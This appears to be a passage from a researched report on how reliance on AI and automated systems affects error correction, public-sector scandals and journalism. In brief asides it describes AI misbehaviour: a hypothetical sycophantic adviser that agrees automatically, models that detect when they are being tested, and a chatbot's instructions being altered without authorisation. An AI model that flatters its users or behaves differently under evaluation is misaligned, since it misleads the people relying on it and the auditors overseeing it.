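It is much less certain whether people's mistakes become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This somewhat exaggerates their similarity, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

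Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also measured the "after" forecasts in early 2023, when few forecasters could have been relying on AI for long. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's.

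Research on whether AI narrows the range of people's ideas has a similar gap. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's answers did. This shows that the models' answers cover a narrow range, but not that their users' ideas have converged. Qiu and colleagues analysed chat records and found mixed evidence of convergence among users.

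An assistant that flatters its users could instead preserve the differences between their opinions while making each person too confident to notice a failure. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that a scheme is working and asks an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the official should become 90% confident. If the adviser is an AI that agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest judgement with the same 80% accuracy, its agreement should raise the official's confidence only to 78%. An official who believed the AI was independent would still become 90% confident.

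If the scheme is failing, an independent adviser would tell the official so 80% of the time, but the flattering AI would do so only 40% of the time. When the flattering AI disagrees with the official, its disagreement is as informative as anyone else's. Officials could protect against flattery by asking for an assessment without revealing which answer they want.

### When deferring is rational

These results do not prove that people should trust AI less. In the dermatology experiment, the doctors' accuracy after seeing the AI's answers was 82.6%, but Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

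Philosophers call the policy of accepting every answer *preemptionism*. If a source is reliably better than you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing in your weaker judgement makes you less accurate on average. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this view but rejects it. He argues that an AI's answer should count as a strong reason alongside the user's own. Users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

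- the question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- they have relevant evidence that it probably did not consider.

The last condition is especially important for feedback signals. A housing officer who has stood in a damp flat may know something that is not in the file, and it would be irrational to discard that knowledge because the AI is usually right. The dermatology test, by contrast, favoured the AI because the written question contained everything needed to answer it.

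Lange hopes that asking people to watch for these conditions will also maintain their skills. But two of the conditions depend on other people still judging for themselves. Nobody collects evidence of recurring errors if every officer defers, and other AI systems won't disagree if they share the error. Each officer could then follow Lange's rule correctly and still find no reason to doubt the AI, because everyone else had deferred.

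An officer who judges independently is therefore slightly less likely to be right, but gives the office a check on the AI. Individual officers have little reason to accept being wrong more often for the office's benefit, so an office that wants independent judgement will probably have to require it from some of its staff. In the five-reviewer example, the reviewer who never consulted AI was there to provide this check.

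Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think relying on AI has a drawback even when the AI is right, because people don't evaluate the information themselves. A search engine returns several documents for the user to judge, but a chatbot returns one finished answer. They call the resulting condition *epistemia*, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

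For a single correct answer, this loss seems minor. Few people would be better off working out a train timetable for themselves. The argument is stronger for a whole society, which needs people to be in the habit of checking answers because some will be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues base much of their case on the claim that language models do no genuine reasoning. That claim is disputable, and their case doesn't need it, because an AI that reasoned well could still lead people to stop checking. Giving users the sources may not restore the habit, since the dermatology doctors were least resistant to wrong answers when the citations seemed to support them.

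### Fewer errors, but harder to find

People have always depended on experts they could not check, as patients do on doctors and ministers do on statisticians. If AI is more accurate than the advisers it replaces, relying on it should reduce the total number of mistakes, and refusing to rely on it would harm people for the sake of a principle. The results from Chanda and colleagues support this argument, and also show what happens to the mistakes that remain.

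| Doctors' answers out of 736 | Before seeing the AI's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in total | 215 | 128 |
| Wrong where the AI was right | 171 | 67 |
| Wrong where the AI was also wrong | 44 | 61 |

The doctors made 40% fewer errors, but the AI had the right answer for only 52% of the remaining errors, compared with 80% of the original ones. A hospital that used the same AI to check its doctors would find fewer mistakes, both because the doctors made fewer and because the AI would catch a smaller share of them. The hospital might then conclude that the doctors had improved more than they had.

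Fewer errors can do more harm if they last longer. Suppose an office wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people a year and takes an average of one year to correct each case. Each year's mistakes leave people without benefits for a combined 100 years. If AI halves the number of wrongful refusals but the office then takes an average of three years to correct each one, the total rises to 150 years. With half as many errors, the total falls only if the average delay less than doubles. Human experts share blind spots too, so how long errors last with AI should be compared with how long the experts' own errors lasted, which in some professions was decades.

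Most of the experiments can't measure that delay. They test individuals on short tasks, while the claim about feedback signals concerns institutions over years. In an institution, appeals, audits and colleagues may catch what one person misses, though those colleagues may all consult the same AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure whether people are gaining skills but are too small to follow a whole workforce, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people have learned. The colonoscopy studies, whose results conflict, come closest to following professionals at work over a long period.

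A better test would randomly choose which offices use AI, then follow all of them for several years. Independent experts would re-examine a sample of cases without AI, so that researchers could count the errors and record how long each went undetected. Researchers could also plant known mistakes in the AI's recommendations, with safeguards to stop them affecting real claimants, and see whether staff caught fewer each year. If errors fell and staff kept finding the planted mistakes, AI would resemble any other good expert. If staff caught fewer of them, the office would be depending on the AI never to develop a serious fault, even if its overall errors had fallen.

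Even without a trial, an office could ask staff to record their own answers to a sample of cases before seeing the AI's, as Chanda and colleagues did. This would take extra time, but it would preserve some independent judgements and show how often staff gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

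## Case histories: automated decisions whose errors stayed hidden

Inquiries, auditors and courts have worked out how long some institutions kept making the same mistake. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the UK Post Office's Horizon system and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. Most of the software followed simple rules or did ordinary accounting, and the errors stayed hidden mainly because of the law and how the institutions behaved.

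### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government checked for under-reported earnings by taking each person's income from tax records, often for a whole year, and dividing it evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported, they had to explain the difference or repay the supposed overpayment.

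Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The year's total of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate $13,000 in unreported income for the half-year on benefits. Such cases were common. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, writes that the department's data showed steady incomes for fewer than one in ten of its clients.

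Officers used to investigate such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that under Robodebt the recipients had to find the evidence. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Beach, the judge who approved the final settlement, records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people.

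The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the law. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* dates the advice to November, while Kyrou dates it to December. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while the proposal was being prepared.

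People who disputed a debt could go to a tribunal, which heard them in private and did not publish its first-level rulings. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department never challenged an adverse ruling at the second level, where decisions usually became public. Its lawyers generally concluded that there were no grounds for a challenge, but in one recommendation in May 2018 they also warned that a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The department kept using averaging, reasoning that some tribunal members had accepted it.

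Some of those responsible had not read the rulings. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch told a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission, that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. A text search for "averaging" would probably have found the relevant ones.

Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also found, in a passage Beach quotes, that the minister had used information about individual recipients in the media, which discouraged criticism and made complaints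 less credible.

In April 2018, *Robo-Debt Illegality*, a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, said that the government was wrong in law and had spent two years avoiding any test of its argument. A court case finally forced the government to change its position. According to BTW Media, the government's most senior legal adviser concluded in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful, and the government soon conceded a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. It stopped relying on averaging alone that November.

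The litigation was much less successful at establishing who had known the scheme was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement of $112 million. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, which took account of a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

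### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance, based on their own income estimates. The tax authority applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis, so a small flaw in an application could lead to a huge repayment demand. The law had no hardship clause allowing officials to make exceptions, as van Nispen (2024) pointed out when he presented the findings of a parliamentary inquiry.

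This rule caused most of the harm and needed no sophisticated software. But the authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model learned from past cases and took nationality into account, so the Dutch case is a partial exception among the four.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for redress, and parents recognised as victims had received an average of €40,400 each, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, according to information given to the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average suggests roughly 42,000 recognised parents. That may overstate the number whom the authority wronged, since the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026)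 responds to reports of possible overcompensation.

In March 2017 a specialist at the Dutch tax authority wrote a memo advising it to compensate parents in one group of cases. The authority did not follow the advice, and the memo came to light only during a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, according to a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022) lists places where the memo was missing, including a timeline that parliament had requested and the material available to an official committee. That committee criticised the system's harshness but not anyone's conduct, and the document argues that the memo would have made a difference.

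The memo is the earliest warning with a firm date, but parents had been objecting since at least 2014. For years the courts accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so parents could lose their appeals even with a sympathetic judge. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* blames all three branches of the state for ignoring people and the law in a hardened political climate. It took a persistent lawyer, newspaper and television reporters, and two members of parliament to connect the cases. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

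### Horizon

The Post Office relies on self-employed sub-postmasters to run most of its branches. From 1999 it gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for them. For some the amounts were small, while others went to prison, according to *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

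The Independent reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Many more lost money or their businesses without being convicted. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that over 10,000 people are seeking redress.

Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in north Wales, reported an unexplained shortfall within months of getting Horizon in 2000. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records that the Post Office insisted in such cases that the losses were real and the data wholly reliable. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that senior staff had "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate (quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). They had a strong reason to, because admitting to bugs would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction.

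The courts made this easier. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held that evidence in its error records. A sub-postmaster on trial alone had little chance of getting them. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, reported on several similar cases in 2009, and 555 claimants eventually sued together. Their lawyers obtained the records, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Most of the convictions stood until 2024, when Parliament overturned hundreds at once after a television drama revived public anger.

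### MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a $47 million computer system decide whether people had committed fraud, without active human oversight. A fault in importing data often left the system without information it needed, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars.

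The system made 53,633 fraud findings in that period. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, which meant at least 20,000 false accusations. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 more cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) states that it had reversed 47.5% of those examined that year. If that rate held for all 28,000, there would be about 13,300 more false accusations. According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

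Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, so appeals should have exposed the problem early. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Who dismissed the warnings is less clear than in the other cases. The agency had designed the system to run without people, so many objections may never have reached anyone who could act on them.

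Local television reporters publicised individual cases during 2015. That autumn the agency said employees would start checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Audits, lawsuits and a newspaper's request for public records then revealed how many people the agency had wrongly accused.

### How long correction took

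In the table, "correction" means the date the authority stopped the harmful practice or a court rejected it. Refunds and compensation took longer in every case.

| Case | Harm began | First dated warning | Correction | Delay from start | Delay from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | About 5 years |
| Dutch benefits | By 2014 | March 2017 | October 2019 | At least 5 years | 2 years 7 months |
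| Horizon | 1999 | 2000 | December 2019 | About 20 years | About 19 years |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | About spring 2015 | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | About 4 months |

The delay measured from the first warning depends on which records survive, so each system's start date is a safer basis for comparison. The response to MiDAS's errors seems quick only because nobody has dated the earlier complaints. Robodebt's delay is the most troubling, because the government had the correct legal answer before it sent any demands.

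### What the cases have in common

In all four cases the accused had to disprove the accusation, usually without the records they needed. Robodebt went back as far as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from years earlier. Sub-postmasters had to find faults in software they could not inspect. The Federal Court of Australia described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between welfare recipients and the state.

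Victims also had little way of knowing about each other. Sub-postmasters have testified that Post Office helpline staff told them nobody else was having trouble. The recipient and the department knew about each of the 431 tribunal rulings against averaging, but people who appealed later couldn't cite them. Viewed one at a time, these disputes looked like individual mistakes. Lawyers and reporters had to collect many cases before anyone could trace the harm to the system.

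Authorities often kept test cases away from the courts, though this was clearer in some countries than others. Carney accuses the Australian government of gaming the tribunal's decisions and early test cases. In Britain, many sub-postmasters repaid money they didn't owe or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. Parents in the Netherlands got to court, but the judges applied the same harsh rule as the tax authority.

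Many officials trusted the output, as experiments on automation bias would predict, but that explains only part of the delay. In Australia some officials knew of the legal problem and hid it, and at the Post Office senior staff defended data that they knew, or should have known, could be wrong. Training staff to question a computer helps when they sincerely trust it too much, but it does little about concealment. Exposing concealment requires outsiders with the power to demand documents.

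Even those outsiders can fail. The Royal Commission's preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), names four official watchdogs that did nothing to hinder the scheme. A fifth, the Administrative Review Council, monitored how federal agencies made decisions and might have helped, but the government stopped funding it in the same 2015–16 budget that introduced Robodebt.

### What learning systems could add

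Recent audits suggest that ordinary programming still causes serious trouble. Carney describes two 2025 reviews of an Australian system that suspends jobseekers' payments when they seem to have missed an obligation. The law had been changed to require someone to consider each person's circumstances before imposing certain penalties, but the Ombudsman found that the agency had never programmed this change into the system. The consultancy Deloitte could not confirm that any part of the system was lawful. In one quarter the system issued payment suspensions to 194,670 of 641,135 people. It also counted a 28-day deadline from the wrong date, which put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments.

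Faults like these stay hidden until someone compares the program with the law, but are then easy to explain. Carney, a tribunal member, rejected Robodebt's averaging in a March 2017 ruling, and his reasoning applied to everyone whose debt depended on it. But a system that learns from past cases may have no rule that anyone can state or refute. Suppose it wrongly accuses 2% of honest claimants overall but 10% of those with two part-time jobs. Someone in that group can prove that their own result is wrong, but the agency can reply that every system makes some mistakes. Only someone with thousands of results can show that the model treats the group unfairly, and usually only the agency has them.

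Language models could also make errors in automated decisions harder to detect. MiDAS sent people visibly poor explanations. A language model can write each person a clear, specific letter, but the reasons in it may not be the ones that determined the decision. People who receive a convincing explanation may be less likely to appeal. A supplier might also update the model during the year, so that an auditor tests a different system from the one that decided a claim.

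Secrecy can hide errors as much as complexity can. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* notes that Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the program's use in sentencing while acknowledging that it was opaque. The program's owner could disclose more about how it works, and a court or legislature could require the owner to do so.

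Learning systems are easier to examine than people in one respect. An auditor with access can submit thousands of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality or work pattern and compare the answers, which nobody could do with a human caseworker. However, evaluators find that recent AI models often detect signs that they are being tested, so good audit results are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

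### Registers, explanations and incident reports

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, open the underlying rules to independent experts and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Work on the legal framework was still under way in March 2026, according to BTW Media. Some places already have similar measures.

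| Measure | Where it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of algorithms | UK central government departments since 2024, as policy and not statute; US federal agencies, through yearly lists of AI uses | Entries may omit the rule that causes harm |
| Right to information about an automated decision | European Union since 2018 | Covers mainly decisions made without real human involvement |
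| Duty to publish important tribunal rulings and report systemic faults | Australia since October 2024 | Depends on people appealing |
| Duty to report serious AI incidents | EU since August 2025 and California since January 2026, for developers of the most powerful models | Doesn't cover most errors by a benefits agency |

The EU's AI Act has broader rules for high-risk public uses, including registration, explanations and incident reports. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most high-risk requirements, in some cases until December 2027.

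A register of automated decision systems helps only if its entries are specific. An entry that described Robodebt as "matching income data to detect overpayments" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the step that caused the harm, which was dividing annual income into equal parts. The Stimson Center argues that US agencies should also have to publish decision criteria, known limitations and ways to appeal.

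A right to an explanation would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. A letter telling Robodebt recipients "we divided your yearly income by 26" would have shown many of them what was wrong. Dutch parents would have learned that they had lost their entire childcare benefit over a missing document, but the courts already knew that and allowed it. Sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error records, which an explanation of their own accounts would not have included. The EU right has since become stronger. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over a credit score that people must receive an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

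Incident reporting works only if someone first accepts that an incident has occurred. The Post Office would have reported nothing, because it maintained that Horizon was reliable. A numerical trigger would avoid this problem. If agencies had to suspend a system whenever most appeals against its decisions succeeded, MiDAS would easily have met the condition, and the tribunal's rulings on averaging might have stopped Robodebt. An agency could still evade the rule by making appeals difficult or by dropping a debt just before a hearing.

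Australia's new tribunal comes closest to this approach. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems in its cases, and it must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal, believes it would have tackled Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers. That is plausible, since the old tribunal already had the right answer and mainly lacked a way to bring it to others' attention. But the roughly 545 rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 800 people affected. At that rate, a fault that harmed a few hundred people might never reach the tribunal.

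### The failures nobody found

All four cases came to light because the harm was severe enough that victims, lawyers and reporters pursued them for years. Smaller errors attract less attention. Carney describes another Australian benefits error, in how the agency divided earnings between two payment periods. It could make payments slightly too high or too low, and it went undetected from 2004 to 2020, more than three times as long as Robodebt lasted.

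The delays in these scandals are a poor guide to automated decisions in general. The table omits failures that nobody has noticed, which could last longer than any it lists. It also omits the many faults that agencies fix within days, before anyone considers an inquiry.

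## Monitoring data on journalism and free criticism

Reporters helped expose all four of those scandals, so a society with fewer reporters, or more frightened ones, would probably have found them later. Several organisations track the health of journalism every year, and most of their figures are getting worse. News publishers are losing readers and income, partly because of AI. Governments are using the law and force against journalists, mostly without AI. Some governments also use AI to censor people, slant what they read or monitor what they say.

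### Fewer visits to news sites

| What was counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to leading US news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |
| Visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the US | July 2024 to July 2026 | −37% |
| Visits to the same 50 sites | July 2023 to July 2026 | About −22% |
| Google referrals to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Weekly page views, publishers worldwide | 2024 to 2025 | −6% |

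The first row comes from *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), which reports a fall from about 68 million visits to 47.6 million. These are probably monthly averages per site, since the biggest sites together receive billions of visits a month. The starting point, November 2024, exaggerates the decline because there was a presidential election that month.

The figures for the 50 biggest sites come from *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026). July 2024 was an exceptional month, in which a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race, so the quieter July 2023 is a fairer baseline. But Tobitt's list contains only sites that were still among the 50 biggest in 2026, so it leaves out some that shrank the most. American politics can't explain the whole decline, because British news sites lost 26% of their traffic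 in a year, according to TechCentral.ie.

The best evidence on AI's part in this is an experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places among its search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the ordinary results up. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen report that people clicked on 39.8% fewer ordinary links when a summary appeared. People who saw the summaries did not search more often and were no more satisfied with their searches.

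Summaries appeared in about 42% of searches. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, the summaries cut total clicks by about 17%. That is less than half of the 40% fall in Google referrals that Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, citing the analytics company Chartbeat. Summaries already existed when that year began, so only their spread since then could have added to the fall. The experiment covered desktop searches for all kinds of websites, and Google withholds summaries from some searches about breaking news. Other causes of the fall may include Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, changes in how Google ranks sites, and people asking a chatbot instead of searching.

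Lost search traffic is also only part of the decline. Search supplied about 32% of visits to Tobitt's 50 sites in 2024 and 30% in 2026, so search accounts for roughly a third of the visits they lost. The rest came from people who used to arrive in other ways, such as by typing in the address. Tobitt points to audiences moving to social media and individual writers. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters, nearly tripled in three years, and some of its newsletters contain original reporting.

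The worldwide fall in page views is much smaller, and Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) treats it as normal for a year without a big election. But small publishers lost the most search traffic, which could weaken feedback signals because a small paper may be the only one that sends a reporter to council meetings.

### Income and jobs

AI companies pay some publishers for their articles, though few disclose the terms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with its owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon's payment is about 1% of the *Times*'s revenue. Google has also been testing payments, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

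Agarwal and Sen doubt that licensing can replace lost visits, since a visitor may later subscribe, while a licence fee creates no relationship with readers. Large publishers can bargain for a fee, but small ones mostly can't. Licensing could also leave news organisations dependent on the technology companies they need to investigate.

Publishers can also lose visitors when they refuse to supply AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of top publishers told AI companies' software not to copy their sites. Visits to large publishers that did this fell by about 7% within six weeks, compared with those that had not.

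Employment at American newspapers was falling sharply long before AI was widely used. Fortune (2025) reports that they employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2025, which is an average fall of just under 7% a year. In the last of those years the fall was 7%, according to the Medill Local News Initiative, a research project at Northwestern University. AI had therefore not visibly sped up the job losses by 2025.

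Closures appear to have accelerated in 2026. The project had counted 136 in the previous year, a little over two a week. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that the rate has since risen to nearly three a week. Another 26 counties lost their last local news source, the largest yearly increase in at least five years, bringing the number of counties without one to 238. In southern Illinois, five counties along a 130-mile stretch now have essentially no local journalism. The count doesn't separate the effect of AI from older causes such as the loss of print advertising.

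Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers had responded to AI by hiring fewer journalists. The share of their job advertisements for editorial work rose. But the study focuses on the period before May 2024, when Google introduced its AI summaries, and a company can advertise jobs while cutting more jobs than it fills.

Some companies blame lost traffic for cuts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. That period began seven months before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not have caused all of the fall. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that in November 2026, executives at McClatchy, a 169-year-old American newspaper company, told employees that local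 journalism was no longer a viable business.

So far, there is strong evidence that AI reduces visits to publishers' sites, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced the amount of reporting. If AI does cause newspapers to close, borrowing costs and corporate misconduct may rise, as they did after earlier closures.

### News from chatbots

Few people have replaced newspapers with chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed across dozens of countries used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called it their main source. Use was highest among young people and those who already followed the news closely, and did not rise in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette.

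In the 27 countries where the survey asked about it, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story. That is nearly half of the 9% who used chatbots for news, though people may overstate how often they click through.

About a third of users asked chatbots whether a news source was reliable. This was especially common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor. A chatbot outside the government's control could help people there find honest reporting, but one influenced by the government could steer them away from it.

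### Law and force

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, publishes a yearly index of 180 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 100 on its political, economic, legal, social and security conditions, and averages the five scores. The scores combine a count of attacks on journalists with answers to a questionnaire from specialists in each country. A country that scores below 55 overall falls into one of the two worst categories, "difficult" or "very serious".

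Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) records the lowest average score in the index's 25 years. The two worst categories contain 52.2% of countries, up from 13.7% in 2002. But the organisation changed its method in 2022 and warned against careless comparison with earlier years, so the long-term trend is less certain than the change since 2025. Over that last year, legal conditions worsened in 110 of the 180 countries, more than any other part of the index.

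Anne Bocandé, the organisation's editorial director, blames authoritarian states, politicians, predatory businesses and poorly regulated online platforms. The organisation does not mention AI in its account of the 2026 results. In April 2026 Russia was holding 48 journalists in prison, and a Hong Kong court had recently sentenced the publisher Jimmy Lai to 20 years. The US fell seven places to 64th, which the organisation attributes to President Trump's attacks on the press, police violence and cuts to international broadcasters.

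AI could contribute indirectly to restrictions on journalists, because convincing fakes give governments a better excuse for laws against false information. Tunisia prosecutes journalists under a law against "false information", and Turkish prosecutors bring charges of "disinformation". Governments have never needed deepfakes to silence reporters, however, and some of these laws may catch actual fakes.

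### Pressure on statisticians

Governments can also weaken criticism by interfering with the figures that critics use. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Large revisions are a normal result of late responses from employers, and the commissioner does not calculate the figures herself.

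The dismissal gives the next commissioner a reason to worry about publishing bad news and the public a reason to question good news, though it doesn't show that later figures were false. A government can do similar damage by withholding figures. China suspended its youth unemployment figures in August 2023, after the rate reached a record 21.3%, and resumed publishing them five months later with a new method that excluded students.

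AI played no part in either decision. It may limit the damage, since outside economists can use it to estimate employment from job advertisements or satellite images. But they usually need trustworthy official figures to calibrate those estimates.

### Censorship, slanted answers and surveillance

Older censorship software searched for forbidden words, so people evaded it with puns and coded phrases. A language model can recognise a forbidden subject even when the writer avoids those words. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, apparently built to help a language model flag sensitive material. The texts included a complaint about police extorting money from business owners and accounts of rural poverty. The model was to give top priority to subjects including pollution, food safety, financial fraud and labour disputes, which are subjects on which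 a government most needs to hear complaints. Nobody has established who built the system or how widely it was used.

Chatbots can also be censored. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, refused to answer about a third of them, while American models refused under 3%. Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which probably explains much of the gap, although models may also pick up a slant from censored training text.

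A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, unlike an answer that leaves out the main criticism of a policy. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 comparison of 14 models from China, Russia and the West, found both refusals and omissions in models from every region, mostly on subjects sensitive in the developer's home country.

One person can slant a chatbot's answers for all its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so odd, and a subtler change might have lasted much longer.

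Even without political interference, chatbots may narrow what people read. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), experiments show that people see fewer points of view when they use a language model than when they use ordinary search. The answers also cited fewer highly credible sources. Adding links made people trust an answer more, even when the links were wrong.

Surveillance leads people to censor themselves. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Reading those articles was legal. AI makes it practical to read everyone's posts instead of a sample. In 2025 American news reports described a State Department programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media for grounds to revoke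 their visas. Three unions sued that October, saying that members had deleted posts or stopped writing about politics. Their evidence comes from people with a stake in the case, and nobody has measured how much of the fear comes from the AI rather than the threat of deportation.

### What a ruler can learn by watching everyone

Self-censorship is also a problem for rulers, because people who fear punishment hide their discontent. The more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler knows about what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

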